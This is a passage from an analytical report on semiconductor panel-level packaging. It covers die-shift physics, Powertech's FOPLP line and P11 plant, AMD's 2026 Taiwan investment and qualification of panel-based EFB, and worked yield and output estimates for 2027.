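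On a chip-first panel, only adhesive holds the chips in place while thick epoxy flows around them. In *Die shift prediction of fan out panel level packages*, Sung, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with Innolux, a Taiwanese display maker that also develops panel packaging, to study the resulting movement on a panel of 36 chips. They first simulated the adhesive tape as equally stiff at all temperatures, which gave a predicted maximum shift of 12.9 micrometres. They then pressed a fine probe into the tape's adhesive layers and found that the layers lost between half and two-thirds of their stiffness at 175 degrees. With softer tape in the simulation, the predicted maximum rose to 19.2 micrometres.

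The chip nearest the outer corner moved farthest. Another moved only 1.1 micrometres because the bending of the panel and the flow of the epoxy pushed it in opposite directions. The results agreed well with Innolux's measurements at five of the nine positions the team compared, and less well at the other four. A shift of 19 micrometres would matter little for a power chip with large contacts, but it is about half the distance between contacts in AMD's 2.5D packages, enough to put a contact midway between two pads.

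A lithography machine can correct for some of this movement, usually by measuring a few marks and then shifting, rotating or stretching the whole pattern to fit. Chip Scale Review's *Overcoming FOPLP Die Placement Error* (2020) reports tests on a panel of dummy chips in which this did not work, because the hardening epoxy had moved the chips unevenly. The process allowed errors of up to 15 micrometres. Aligning the machine to each chip separately would have kept every chip within that limit, but would have been unacceptably slow. According to the article, exposing the chips in groups of nine would also have kept them all within the limit.

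The chips often shift in a regular pattern, so a factory can also compensate by placing each one slightly off target. Using a carrier that expands at nearly the same rate as silicon helps too, according to Design007 Magazine. Chip-last avoids most of the problem, which is a second reason to use it for AI processors.

### Fine wires and even copper

Even a well-aligned pattern can blur where the panel's surface is too high or too low. A lens that prints finer lines has a smaller depth of focus, the range of heights over which its image stays sharp. Halving the line width shrinks this range to about a quarter. A bend that is harmless for 10-micrometre wires can therefore ruin 2-micrometre ones, and a large panel has more places where this can happen.

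Early work on panels used fairly coarse wires. *Feasibility study of fan-out panel-level packaging for heterogeneous integrations* (2019) describes a four-chip package made on a panel of 508 by 508 millimetres, with wires 10 micrometres wide that the team made on circuit-board equipment. Hsu wrote a year later that chip-last packaging could achieve wires less than one micrometre wide because the carrier provides a flat surface, but he gave no results from a production line. In *Fan-Out RDL-first Panel-Level Packaging for Heterogeneous Integration*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2020) built a chip-last package on a panel almost exactly the size of Powertech's. The package held one chip of 10 by 10 millimetres and two smaller ones, which is tiny for an AI module, and the team used simulation to assess how well it would withstand heating and cooling.

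Larger panels are harder to plate, too. The current enters through contacts at the panel's edge and reaches the middle through the thin copper film. The film resists the current, so copper tends to build up faster near the edge. Areas with few wires also plate at a different rate from areas with many. Factories even out the current with shields and extra electrodes, and keep the solution moving across the surface. They have to design this equipment for a particular panel size.

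Uneven copper changes the resistance of the wires and gives the next layer an uneven base. It may also affect warpage, because the amount of copper in a layer determines how it expands. In Hu's simulations, the wiring layer with the most copper was under the greatest stress.

### What changes when the panel contains bridges

With bridges, the densest wires are inside silicon that a wafer factory has already made, so the panel's own RDL can be coarser and easier to make. For ASE's new panel line, LaPedus gives wires and gaps of 2 micrometres each in packages without bridges and 8 micrometres each in packages with them. Wires of 8 micrometres are close to what researchers had made on panels by 2019, while 2 micrometres would need much better focus and a flatter surface.

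In return, the factory has to place every bridge accurately. If each 50 by 60 millimetre module has nine bridges, a panel with 72 modules needs 648 bridges, compared with 144 on a wafer. One misplaced bridge can spoil a module because the processor on top has to line up with several bridges.

Distance adds to the difficulty. The glass that Hu's team used in its tests expands by 3.8 parts per million for each degree. If the panel is 5 degrees warmer during placement than the machine assumes, a point at the middle of one edge moves away from the centre by:

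255 mm × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 5 ≈ 0.0048 mm, or 4.8 micrometres

The edge of a wafer would move 2.9 micrometres. A placement machine can correct for an even expansion like this by measuring marks across the panel, but it cannot correct for the epoxy shrinking later, when the factory covers the bridges with mould compound. Soldering the bridges to the lower RDL helps because it holds them more firmly than tape holds a chip. Any remaining movement has to be small enough for the upper RDL to connect with the bridges' contacts.

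Sung's tests and those in Chip Scale Review used chip-first panels without bridges, so their figures for movement are probably too high for PiFO. They do suggest that problems would appear first near the corners. A factory could leave the outermost sites empty, but with 80-millimetre modules, the outer ring holds 20 of the panel's 36 sites.

### Powertech's panels from 2016 to 2025

According to its award entry, Powertech's automated panel line dates to 2016 and was the first in the world. In July 2018 its chairman, DK Tsai, said the line had cost NT$3 billion and that the company had spent three years learning to use the technology, according to 蘋果日報's *力成:先進封裝門票到手* (2018). He expected large volumes in 2020. System makers from Taiwan and Japan had visited the line, and Powertech was still trying to win their orders.

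The earliest products to appear in press reports were power management chips, which regulate voltage. In May 2018 DIGITIMES reported, citing industry sources, that Powertech had won orders for them from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors. These chips are small and have few contacts, so they can tolerate wide wires and some movement during moulding.

In September 2018, Powertech nevertheless broke ground on a third plant in the Hsinchu Science Park and said it would invest NT$50 billion (then about $1.6 billion) over five years, almost 17 times the cost of the first line. Wang (2018) reported in *Powertech to build advanced packaging fab* that the plant would start in the second half of 2020 and make chips for AI, connected devices and self-driving vehicles.

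Production began on a smaller scale. The award entry dates volume production to 2019, and I-Connect007 lists Powertech, Samsung and Nepes among the companies that could make panel packages in volume by that year. In September 2019 DIGITIMES reported orders for AI and networking chips from design companies in China and Taiwan. It named no customers among the American designers of AI accelerators, the part of the industry that would later matter most.

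The larger volumes did not arrive on schedule. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reported on a results briefing, apparently from January 2021, at which Powertech said its existing panel capacity was full. The company planned to add more at the end of the year and begin mass production with it in the middle of the next. If this was the capacity planned for the new plant, it was up to two years late. The full line is also weak evidence of demand, because Powertech does not say how many panels the line can process.

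In July 2024 DIGITIMES described Powertech as developing FOPLP and looking for chip designers to work with. Powertech had already been producing panels for five years, so DIGITIMES probably meant a more advanced version. A TechPowerUp post, apparently from the same year, explained that panel wiring was not yet as fine as wafer-level wiring, which limited the technology to mature, cost-sensitive products such as power management chips. According to the post, AMD was talking to Powertech and ASE about packaging PC processors, and to TSMC and SPIL about packaging its AI GPUs.

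The market for panel packaging was still small in 2024. LaPedus reports in *Taiwan’s Powertech Expands Panel-Level Packaging Capacity* that the research firm Yole estimates worldwide revenue that year at about $160 million, from almost 80,000 panels. That is about $2,000 per panel. All of that revenue would equal less than 7 per cent of Powertech's 2025 sales.

Powertech's statements became much more confident in 2025. In July, Han and Chen's *PTI overcomes awkward phase with FOPLP, expects major growth from 2026* reported Tsai's view that customers had responded well to the new panel products. By September, the company hoped to enter the AI server supply chain before its rivals, according to Han and Chen's *PTI aims to be first FOPLP supplier in AI server supply chain*. TrendForce reported the same month that Powertech had reached a 90 per cent yield in trials and expected more than 95 per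 cent in 2026. It did not say what kind of package the trials involved, and a yield from simple packages would be weak evidence of the yield for modules with bridges and HBM.

In October, customers had booked all of Powertech's panel capacity, according to Han and Li's *Powertech secures full FOPLP bookings ahead of US$1B expansion*. The company then bought a factory in the Hsinchu Science Park from the display maker AUO for NT$6.9 billion. LaPedus puts its total capital spending at NT$19 billion for 2025, with NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion) planned for 2026 to expand panel packaging. Yole expected the entire panel-packaging market to bring in a little over $650 million a year by 2030, about half of what Powertech planned to spend in 2026. The expansion makes commercial sense only if panel packaging moves from cheap chips to AI processors, which sell for far more. Powertech had not yet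 packaged AI processors on panels in volume.

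## AMD's commitments in Taiwan, May to November 2026

In February 2026, Han and Chen reported that AMD and another American customer, Broadcom, which designs networking chips and custom AI processors, supported Powertech's panel packaging (*AMD and Broadcom back Powertech's FOPLP; monthly revenue to hit NT$3 billion*). The NT$3 billion in the title is presumably revenue from panel packaging alone, because the whole company already averaged about NT$6.2 billion a month in 2025. AMD made its own announcement on 21 May, while Su was visiting Taiwan.

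### More than $10 billion, with no breakdown

AMD said it would invest more than $10 billion in "the Taiwan ecosystem", meaning its suppliers and manufacturing partners there. Ten billion dollars is 29 per cent of AMD's 2025 revenue. AMD said it would use the money to expand its partnerships and increase advanced packaging capacity for AI systems. It did not say over what period it would invest, how it would divide the money among companies or what it counts as an investment.

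The definition matters because AMD already spends heavily with these suppliers. Paying for a new plating machine lets a supplier process more panels, but placing an order that AMD would have placed anyway adds no capacity.

AMD named eleven partners in packaging, substrates and server manufacturing, counting SPIL separately from its parent, ASE. TSMC was not one of them. AMD described Venice's production at TSMC in a separate statement the same day, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD unveils US$10 billion Taiwan AI investment* (2026). However, supply chain sources quoted in DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026) said AMD also wanted to use the investment to strengthen its ties with TSMC. It is therefore unclear whether any of the $10 billion pays for wafers or CoWoS.

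At the end of the release, AMD classed its plans for the $10 billion investment as forward-looking statements, the legal term for expectations that may not come true, so AMD can still change those plans. The risks it listed included low manufacturing yields and shortages of memory, substrates and equipment. American listed companies attach such warnings to most announcements, so the list is not evidence of any special doubt about Taiwan.

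### What AMD qualified with Powertech

AMD was working with ASE, SPIL and others to develop and qualify the next generation of wafer-based EFB, which it connected with Venice. It had already qualified "the industry's first 2.5D panel-based EFB interconnect" with Powertech, but it named no product for the panel version. Being first is less significant than it sounds, because EFB is AMD's own design and few other companies could have been trying to make it on panels.

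To qualify a packaging process, a chip company usually has sample packages made with the materials and machines planned for production. It repeatedly heats and cools them, exposes them to damp and runs current through them for long periods, then checks them for cracked joints, separated layers and changes in electrical resistance. SPIL's 3,000 temperature cycles were one such test. AMD has not described its tests on Powertech's packages.

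Passing such tests shows that a factory can build the structure on a panel and that the good packages are likely to last. This is progress for Powertech, whose bridges have to stay in place across a panel much larger than a wafer. Before May, the public evidence for Powertech's AI packaging came mostly from the company itself. AMD's praise adds to that evidence because AMD has little reason to praise a process it does not intend to use.

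The tests do not show how many packages fail during production. Suppose AMD tests 230 packages and none fails. If 1 per cent of such packages were unreliable, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − 0.01)²³⁰ ≈ 0.10

AMD could then be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 packages would fail in the same conditions. But all 230 had passed inspection before the test began. The reliability result would be the same whether Powertech had started 250 packages to get those 230, a yield of 92 per cent, or 500, a yield of 46 per cent. At the lower yield, more than half of the packages would be waste, some with working 2-nanometre chips inside.

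AMD also used the word "interconnect", which refers to the connection between chips, not to a complete processor. AMD would normally test the actual processor in the new package before placing volume orders, and would repeat some of the tests if production moved to another line. Powertech's schedule leaves about 13 months between AMD's announcement and mass production in mid-2027, which would give the companies time for this work.

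AMD describes its qualification of the panel technology with Powertech as complete. Its own wording is a better guide than a May article in DIGITIMES, which said the two companies were "validating" the technology. That sounds like an earlier stage, but the difference probably comes from translation. The English article was translated from Chinese, and it also uses "validate" where AMD wrote "qualify" about its work with ASE and SPIL.

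### Which processor comes first

DK Tsai, Powertech's chairman, said in AMD's release that the collaboration supported high-volume production of "next-generation processors like 'Venice.'" His wording could refer to Venice itself, a later server CPU or another large processor. In its own text, AMD doesn't connect Venice to the collaboration and mentions it only with the wafer-based version.

Later reports did not establish which AMD product Powertech will package first. In August, TrendForce, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, listed server CPUs, AI computing chips and advanced optics as the targets of Powertech's panel plant, but that list covers the plant's whole business, including its work for Broadcom.

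A server CPU is the most likely candidate. Tsai gave one as his example, and AMD has already designed Venice for EFB. A CPU package also contains no HBM, so early failures would waste fewer expensive parts than they would with GPU packages. However, Powertech designed its PiFO packages to connect processors with HBM, which suggests it wants GPU work too.

The CPU might be Verano instead of Venice. DIGITIMES reported that AMD also planned to use TSMC's 2-nanometre process for Verano, a data-centre CPU for cloud and AI work where electricity is limited. Venice had entered mass production by May 2026 and would be about a year into production when Powertech's line started. AMD could use the panels to produce more Venice processors, or save them for a newer design and avoid qualifying a second package for Venice.

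### Su's explanation on 22 May

At a press briefing in Taipei the day after the announcement, Su said AMD and its partners would "coinvest" so that capacity would be available for revenue later in 2026 and in 2027, 2028 and 2029 (Taipei Times, 2026). The release had not given even a rough period for the programme. If AMD spread $10 billion evenly over three and a half years, it would spend about $2.9 billion a year, although suppliers have to buy most of their buildings and machines before they can ship anything.

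Su called CoWoS "a great technology" and said AMD was always looking for ways to lower the cost of advanced packaging. "I think it's still early in EFB development," she added. She said AMD would invest in both technologies and divide its products between them according to demand.

She probably described EFB as early because suppliers were still preparing to make the packages in the volumes that a mainstream server CPU needs. In AMD's release, ASE's Steven Tsai similarly spoke of working together "to industrialize EFB". AMD had sold the design since 2021 and had just qualified it on panels, but the 2021 products were accelerators that sold in small numbers, and AMD went back to a full interposer for the next generation.

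AMD cannot move a finished product freely between EFB and CoWoS, because the contacts on a chip have to match the wiring below them. A processor designed for EFB would need at least a new package design and new tests before TSMC could put it on CoWoS. Su was therefore probably talking about how AMD would choose packages for future products.

Su gave cost as the reason for EFB, but unnamed supply chain sources in DIGITIMES inferred from EFB's prominence in the announcement that AMD had limited access to CoWoS. Su called TSMC's CoWoS capability "extremely good" and said capacity would not be a "big concern", but AMD depends on TSMC for all its advanced chips, so she would be unlikely to criticise it in Taipei. The Taipei Times article that quoted her also reported that TSMC had been unable to resolve its CoWoS bottleneck despite two years of faster expansion. A cheaper package from a second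 group of suppliers would be useful to AMD both during a CoWoS shortage and after it ended.

### How AMD's money might reach Powertech

The clearest press statement about AMD's investment came in July, when DIGITIMES's *力成攜博通擴大AI AISC版圖 4億美元合資新加坡FOPLP產線* (2026) reported that AMD, which it described as a major customer, had recently invested in Powertech's panel production line. The article's summary of the news did not give the amount or form of the investment. The article was mainly about Powertech's $400 million joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, which Powertech's board had approved.

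The remark about AMD may refer to a separate payment, or it may just be the reporter's summary of the programme announced in May. AMD named Powertech as a partner in that programme but did not say how much the company would receive. The February headline that AMD and Broadcom "back" the technology is even less specific, because a customer can back a supplier with engineers or orders as well as money.

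AMD could pay for capacity in several ways, and each would give it a different claim on the line.

With a prepayment, AMD gives Powertech cash for machines and later receives a discount on each package. Suppose it pays $100 million in advance and gets $50 off each package. It recovers the money after 2 million packages:

$100 million ÷ $50 = 2 million

If AMD orders only 1 million, it recovers half and loses the other $50 million unless the contract provides for a refund. This partly protects Powertech against weak demand and gives AMD a strong reason to use the line.

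AMD could instead buy the machines and place them in Powertech's factory. Powertech would then normally need AMD's permission to use them for Broadcom or any other customer. If the processor sold badly, AMD would be left with equipment that ASE or TSMC could not easily use, because it is built for one panel size.

Buying Powertech shares would be less direct. Powertech could spend the money on the line, but the shares alone would not entitle AMD to any panels. As a listed company, Powertech would also have to announce any new shares it issued to AMD. DIGITIMES described an investment in the production line rather than the company, which fits equipment or a prepayment better than shares. However, one phrase in a news summary is weak evidence, and Su's "coinvest" could describe any of these arrangements.

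The planned investment in Powertech's panel facility is NT$70 billion, or $2.2 billion, according to TrendForce, which cites the Taipei Times. This is a rough upper limit on what AMD could spend on construction and equipment there, and it equals about 22 per cent of the $10 billion. AMD's real share is probably much smaller, since Powertech is investing its own money and Broadcom is also a customer. The total could be higher if AMD counts payments for finished packages as investment.

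Powertech has said more about orders and schedules than about funding. In late July, Tsai said the AMD project was on schedule and that he was confident of mass production in mid-2027, according to DIGITIMES's *力成FOPLP攜超微拚2027年首家量產 偕同博通衝光通訊商機* (2026). He also said Powertech would be the world's first company to mass-produce AI products with panel packaging. A month later, he announced that AMD and Broadcom had booked the panel capacity, according to *AMD、博通大單到手！「這封裝大廠」本益比給到20倍 目標價上看365元* from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網.

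Tsai's reported remarks do not show whether the bookings are binding contracts, under which customers must pay even if they do not use the line, or reservations that customers may reduce. They also do not show how the two customers divide the capacity. The article also included analysts' advice to buy Powertech shares, with a target price of NT$365. That advice depended on profits forecast for 2027, so it is not independent evidence that the line will be ready.

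### The October visit

Su returned to Taiwan on 6 October, shortly after AMD's market value passed $1 trillion. Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) reported that she met the chairman of Foxconn, the largest maker of electronics for other companies, and senior managers from Quanta, Asus and Acer, and that she planned to visit TSMC in Hsinchu that afternoon. She said the need for more capacity was one reason for her trip.

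Su told reporters that AMD had already raised supply during 2026, then said, "We're going to substantially increase our supply in 2027," according to AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). TechSpot's headline replaced "substantially" with "massively". Su gave no percentage, number of processors or starting figure, so her statement will be hard to check even at the end of 2027. Increases of 30 per cent and 100 per cent could both be called substantial.

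The increase was to cover both CPUs and GPUs. TVBS reported Su as saying that TSMC, the packaging and testing companies and the substrate makers were all expanding. Demand was still above supply. This matches her account in May but does not show how much each supplier would add.

She also said the $10 billion programme was on schedule and that AMD was increasing it, but she did not give the new total. CNA quoted her in English as saying "increasing that number", so AMD should be spending more in total, not just spending the same amount sooner. Some of the increase may go to Powertech, but she did not connect it with panel packaging in her reported remarks.

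Su said AMD used to plan capacity with its partners one or two years ahead but was now discussing the next three to five years, so that all the necessary capacity would be ready together, according to CNA. AMD would not build its own factories. 三立新聞網's *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* (2026) put the five-year planning in its headline and linked it to the memory shortage.

Longer-term planning could help a company like Powertech. A packaging plant costs billions of Taiwan dollars before it earns anything, and if a customer orders only one year ahead, the supplier bears most of that risk. A shared five-year forecast helps the supplier decide how large the plant should be. The forecast does not oblige AMD to buy anything, and Su did not say in these reports whether AMD had replaced its individual purchase orders with longer contracts.

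She again described TSMC as central to packaging, telling reporters that CoWoS and TSMC's other advanced packaging were critical to AMD's future flagship products. She also said that the industry needed more packaging capacity in general and that AMD was looking for packaging innovations throughout the supply chain. That could include Powertech's panels, but she did not mention them in the remarks that CNA published.

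Memory was a separate problem. She said AMD had to secure enough HBM for AI servers as well as memory for CPUs and PCs, and that supply was still tight, TVBS reported. She was due to travel on to South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are based. AMD had already signed a preliminary agreement with Samsung in March on memory for AI and a possible foundry partnership, according to DIGITIMES. Her talks were therefore with memory chip makers, while Phison buys flash from such companies for its drives.

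### Where Powertech and Phison appear

The accounts of the visit in CNA's two reports, the AsiaOne article and the TVBS report do not mention Powertech or Phison. CNA says Su held a closed meeting with suppliers at a Taipei hotel that morning but does not list all the guests. Either company may have attended, but that would not show that AMD had ordered anything from it or that it had a part in the 2027 increase.

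AMD confirmed its partnership with Powertech and the qualification in May. Tsai gave the production date in July and the booked capacity in August. These statements make it reasonable to connect Powertech with the increase and to treat it as part of AMD's plans for the second half of 2027. Su's October promise adds no information about Powertech's share.

Three weeks after the visit, the DIGITIMES headline *力成轉型AI先進封裝「戰略夥伴」 面板級、FCBGA依序量產* (2026) described Powertech as becoming a "strategic partner" in advanced AI packaging, with panel-level packaging and FCBGA entering mass production in turn. FCBGA, or flip-chip ball grid array, is a common package in which the chip sits face down on a substrate with solder balls underneath. Neither the headline nor the summary named AMD as the partner, so the phrase should not be attributed to AMD.

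Phison's link to the plan is much weaker. In May, DIGITIMES listed it among dozens of companies invited to Su's meetings and dinner with Taiwanese partners, along with the motherboard makers Gigabyte and ASRock. The invitation shows that AMD regards Phison as part of its wider business network in Taiwan, but it is not a supply agreement. AMD also did not name Phison among the partners in its $10 billion announcement.

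Phison could benefit from higher AMD sales even without a contract with AMD, because server makers might buy Phison drives for systems with AMD processors.

### What AMD added in November

The first numbers for 2027 came with AMD's third-quarter results, but they cover revenue and power, not chip output. Server revenue was forecast to double, and Kovar reported roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems.

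Revenue can rise faster than the number of processors. If the average price rises by 25 per cent, for example, AMD needs only 60 per cent more processors to double its revenue:

2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6

AMD could charge more because Venice has more cores than the previous generation or because CPUs are scarce. But doubling revenue through prices alone would be difficult, so the forecast supports Su's statement that AMD expects a large increase in supply. The gigawatt figure measures the electricity that the GPU systems will use, not the number of CPUs that AMD will sell in ordinary servers.

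The forecast for servers is more relevant to Powertech if its first AMD product is a CPU. But the forecast covers all of 2027, and Powertech's line isn't due to start until mid-year, so AMD must expect to get much of the increase from TSMC, ASE, SPIL and other suppliers.

The table lists the main claims from February to November. The dates for Tsai's statements and for press reports are those of publication.

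| Claim | Speaker | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Broadcom back Powertech's panel packaging | Taiwanese trade press | February | AMD later confirmed its own partnership; the headline does not specify the kind of support |
| AMD will invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan | AMD | 21 May | Official plan, with no breakdown by company |
| AMD has qualified panel-based EFB with Powertech | AMD | 21 May | Confirmed by AMD, with no yield or first product given |
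| Panel packaging supports processors "like 'Venice'" | DK Tsai, Powertech | 21 May | Supplier's statement in AMD's release; first product not confirmed |
| Phison was on the invitation list for AMD's partner events | Taiwanese trade press | May | Evidence of contact, not of a supply agreement |
| AMD and its partners will co-invest for capacity through 2029 | Lisa Su | 22 May | AMD's stated plan, with no sum for Powertech |
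| AMD has invested in Powertech's panel line | Taiwanese trade press | 17 July | Press report, with no form or amount given |
| Mass production for AMD will start in mid-2027 | DK Tsai | 29 July | Supplier's target |
| AMD and Broadcom have booked the panel capacity | DK Tsai | 30 August | Supplier's statement, with no contract terms or split |
| AMD's supply will rise substantially in 2027 | Lisa Su | 6 October | AMD's stated plan, with no figure |
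| AMD is increasing the $10 billion | Lisa Su | 6 October | AMD's stated plan, with no new total |
| AMD's server revenue will double in 2027 | AMD | November | Company forecast of revenue, not of chip output |

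## Powertech's P11 plant and the mid-2027 production target

P11, a plant in Hsinchu, is Powertech's main base for panel packaging, according to *Powertech's PiFO Gambit* (Brown, 2026). It is probably the advanced packaging plant the company began building in the Hsinchu Science Park in 2018 and hoped to open in 2020. Whether AMD gets processors from it in 2027 depends on Powertech's progress with the machines, the customer tests and the yield.

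### P11 and the former AUO factory

The display factory Powertech bought from AUO is a separate plant, P12. Kuo and Li report in *AUO's Hsinchu exit comes ahead of a major OLED supply shift* that AUO confirmed the sale on 14 November 2025. The plant was a Gen 3.5 display factory, meaning it handled glass sheets of about 600 by 720 millimetres, not much larger than Powertech's panels. TrendForce reported that Powertech bought it mainly to expand panel packaging. Brown describes its purpose more narrowly, as packaging AI chips on substrates and providing space for research.

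The two plants may therefore work on the same processor. P11 makes the module of chips, bridges and wiring, and the module must then be attached to its substrate. If Powertech does that at P12, a delay there would hold up finished processors even when P11 is running well.

In April 2026, Powertech was expanding P11's cleanroom, the dust-free area where panels are processed, and planned to finish by mid-year. It needed the space to install more plating, lithography and chip-placement machines.

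Published figures for the investment range from NT$43 billion to NT$70 billion, but they don't all cover the same spending. Han and Kuo report in *Powertech will invest NT$43.3 billion to accelerate FOPLP* that Powertech announced a plan worth NT$43.3 billion ($1.38 billion) in January. Brown gives NT$44.3 billion over three years, mostly for P11 and P12. The two figures are so close that one may be a misprint. In May, TrendForce reported that Powertech had raised its 2026 capital budget from NT$40 billion to NT$50 billion, but that covers the whole company, including its memory business. The NT$70 billion reported in August is for the panel facility. If it replaced the January figure, the plan grew by 62 per cent in seven months, although the two may cover different periods.

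The capacity figures also differ. Brown gives a target of 6,000 panels a month for P11, with no date. In August, TrendForce, citing the Taipei Times, reported that installed capacity would rise from 1,000 panels a month in 2026 to 5,000 in 2028. The August figures are more useful for judging 2027 because they have dates, and 6,000 may be the most the building can hold. Even 5,000 a month would be 60,000 a year, three-quarters of Yole's estimate of the world total for 2024.

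### From machines to volume production

Powertech first has to install each machine and check it on blank panels. Engineers then run small pilot batches through the whole line and adjust it until the results are consistent. AMD tests processors from the line and decides whether to approve them. A customer that needs processors sooner may ask for risk production before it has all the results, and accept the loss if the processors are faulty. After approval, Powertech increases the volume and works to improve the yield, since some faults appear only after a line has processed thousands of panels.

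| Step | Announced dates and results |
|---|---|
| Tool installation | Cleanroom due by mid-2026; capacity of 1,000 panels a month in 2026 |
| Pilot runs | 90% yield in trials by September 2025; 95% reported in May 2026 |
| Customer approval | AMD had qualified the panel-based connection by May 2026; customer tests due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of the year |
| Risk production | No date announced |
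| Volume production | First half of 2027, later mid-2027 |
| Expansion | 5,000 panels a month in 2028 |

The customer tests due in the second half of 2026 may be AMD's tests of an actual processor, since AMD's May announcement covered only the connection between chips. TrendForce did not name the customer, so the tests could also be Broadcom's.

DIGITIMES's 28 October report on Powertech's briefing described mass production of panel packaging as still to come. If the company has kept to its plan, P11 was then in the middle of customer tests, with about two months left to finish them.

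These tests are hard to speed up. A run of 3,000 temperature cycles, like SPIL's, takes about nine weeks at two cycles an hour. If joints cracked, Powertech would have to find the cause, build new samples and repeat the test. One serious failure in late 2026 could use up most of the time before mid-2027.

### Has the date moved?

At the start of 2026, Powertech's production target was the first half of 2027. DIGITIMES repeated that target in February, Brown in April and TrendForce in May. From late July, Tsai instead gave mid-2027, according to Han's *Powertech bets on AMD FOPLP mass production in 2027* (2026). CNA's *力成FOPLP供貨超微明年量產 博通助切入光通訊* (2026) gave only the year.

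The start has slipped by about a quarter if Powertech originally meant February or March, and not at all if it always meant June. Either way, the company has less room for error than it appeared to have in January, because it is now aiming for the end of its original six-month window, and "mid-2027" could easily stretch to July or August. The date held through the autumn. On 29 October, after the third-quarter results, a Taiwanese brokerage still expected mass production in mid-2027, according to SETN's *明年EPS上看18元！「這封測大廠」搶搭超微FOPLP列車 目標價奔370元*. The brokerage was recommending the shares, so it had no obvious reason to look for delays.

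Powertech's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In 2018 Tsai expected large panel volumes in 2020. In July 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025), he expected the technology to begin contributing revenue in 2026 as non-recurring engineering fees, which customers pay for development work rather than finished packages. The newspaper also reported that most industry experts thought panel packaging would take longer to reach the market. SETN reports that advanced packaging and testing now brings in 30 per cent of Powertech's revenue, but most of that can't come from AI panels, which are not yet in volume production.

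### What low yield would cost

Powertech's price for packaging may matter less to AMD than its yield. Suppose that a processor contains $5,000 of chips and costs $500 to package, and that every failed unit is a total loss. These are invented figures. A good processor then costs:

at 95% yield: $5,500 ÷ 0.95 = $5,789

at 85% yield: $5,500 ÷ 0.85 = $6,471

The difference is about $680, more than the price of the packaging. Even if Powertech packaged the chips for free, a good processor at an 85 per cent yield would cost $5,000 ÷ 0.85 = $5,882, still more than one from a paid supplier with a 95 per cent yield.

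PiFO, Powertech's packaging for AI chips, is claimed to cost about 30 per cent less to make than CoWoS-L. If AMD got the full saving, it would pay $350 for packaging instead of $500. By the same calculation, the advantage would disappear if Powertech's yield fell to 92.4 per cent against a rival's 95, because $5,350 ÷ 0.924 and $5,500 ÷ 0.95 are both about $5,790. A new line's yield can easily be three points below an established one's.

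It also matters when the failures happen. If Powertech caught every failure before attaching the processors, and each one wasted a full $500 of packaging work, a good processor at 85 per cent yield would cost:

$5,000 + ($500 ÷ 0.85) = $5,588

That is $88 more than with no failures, compared with $971 more when the chips are lost too. AMD would therefore want to know the yield after chip attachment, but it is unclear which stage Powertech's reported 95 per cent refers to, and the figure may come from simpler packages. If a module has nine bridges and each has a 99.5 per cent chance of ending up in the right place, only 95.6 per cent of modules have all nine correct, before counting other faults. Brown reports a target of 95 to 98 per cent, which would leave very little room for placement errors.

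### Bookings and the Broadcom venture

By late August, AMD and Broadcom had booked most of Powertech's planned panel capacity, according to *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* (Han, 2026). A few days later, TrendForce cited the Taipei Times for the stronger claim that two major customers had taken all the capacity, and for Tsai's statement that demand was secure through 2030. It also cited an Economic Daily News report that Powertech had no room for other customers in 2027.

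"Most" and "all" may refer to different years or different parts of the plant. Powertech had also reported full bookings in October 2025, before much of the current expansion, so full bookings alone do not show how many panels customers want. Brown wrote in April that several American AI chip designers had placed orders through 2027 and that an American cloud company had reserved capacity. If AMD and Broadcom now have all the capacity, the cloud company may be one of Broadcom's customers.

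AMD may have to share the line during its most difficult months. TrendForce describes the product due in mid-2027 as an AI package that combines HBM with ASICs, chips designed for one customer's purpose. That sounds more like a Broadcom product than an AMD server CPU. Tsai has given the same date for AMD's project, so Powertech may be trying to start making two different products at about the same time, each with its own bridges, tests and faults.

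Reports since July differ on the purpose of Powertech's $400 million joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore. *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture* (Han, 2026) described it as a way to build manufacturing capacity, while Focus Taiwan's *Powertech plans joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore* (2026) said it was for technology development. CNA's July report said the two companies were working on packaging substrates based on FOPLP, and Han's later article said they were developing RDL. The venture could do all of these, starting with development and adding production later.

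Production in Singapore is due to start around 2028, according to TrendForce, so the venture will not take work off P11 in 2027. It could help AMD later if Broadcom moves orders there and frees panel capacity in Hsinchu. Until then, Powertech has to staff two expansions, and experienced panel engineers are scarce because few companies have run panel lines.

### What P11 could add in the second half of 2027

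Neither AMD nor Powertech has announced how many processors P11 will make for AMD. A rough estimate needs five assumptions:

- **Installed capacity:** 2,500 panels a month on average. This is the result if capacity grows steadily from 1,000 at the end of 2026 to 5,000 at the end of 2028.
- **Use:** half of that capacity, as production climbs from nothing in July to full use in December.
- **AMD's share:** half, with Broadcom taking the rest.
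- **Processors per panel:** 60, within the range of 45 to 90 reported for PiFO.
- **Yield:** 85 per cent, lower than Powertech's target because the line is new.

2,500 × 6 months × 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 × 0.85 ≈ 190,000 processors

The result changes a great deal with less or more favourable assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed panels per month | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Capacity in use | 30% | 50% | 80% |
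| AMD's share | one-third | half | two-thirds |
| Processors per panel | 45 | 60 | 90 |
| Yield | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Good processors in six months | 20,000 | 190,000 | 960,000 |

Both ends of the range are unlikely, because all five assumptions would have to turn out badly, or all turn out well. The high case is especially doubtful for large server CPUs, because 90 of them probably would not fit on a panel. At an assumed price of $8,000, the middle estimate would bring AMD about $1.5 billion in revenue. AMD's data-centre products brought in $16.6 billion in all of 2025, and that business should be several times larger by late 2027.

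A late start would reduce 2027 output disproportionately. If production began in October instead of July and increased at the same rate, P11 would operate for half as many months that year and reach only half the production rate by December. AMD would get about a quarter of the middle estimate, or 48,000 processors. Some would not reach customers until 2028, because each module still needs a substrate and final tests after it leaves the panel line.

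### ASE and the claim to be first

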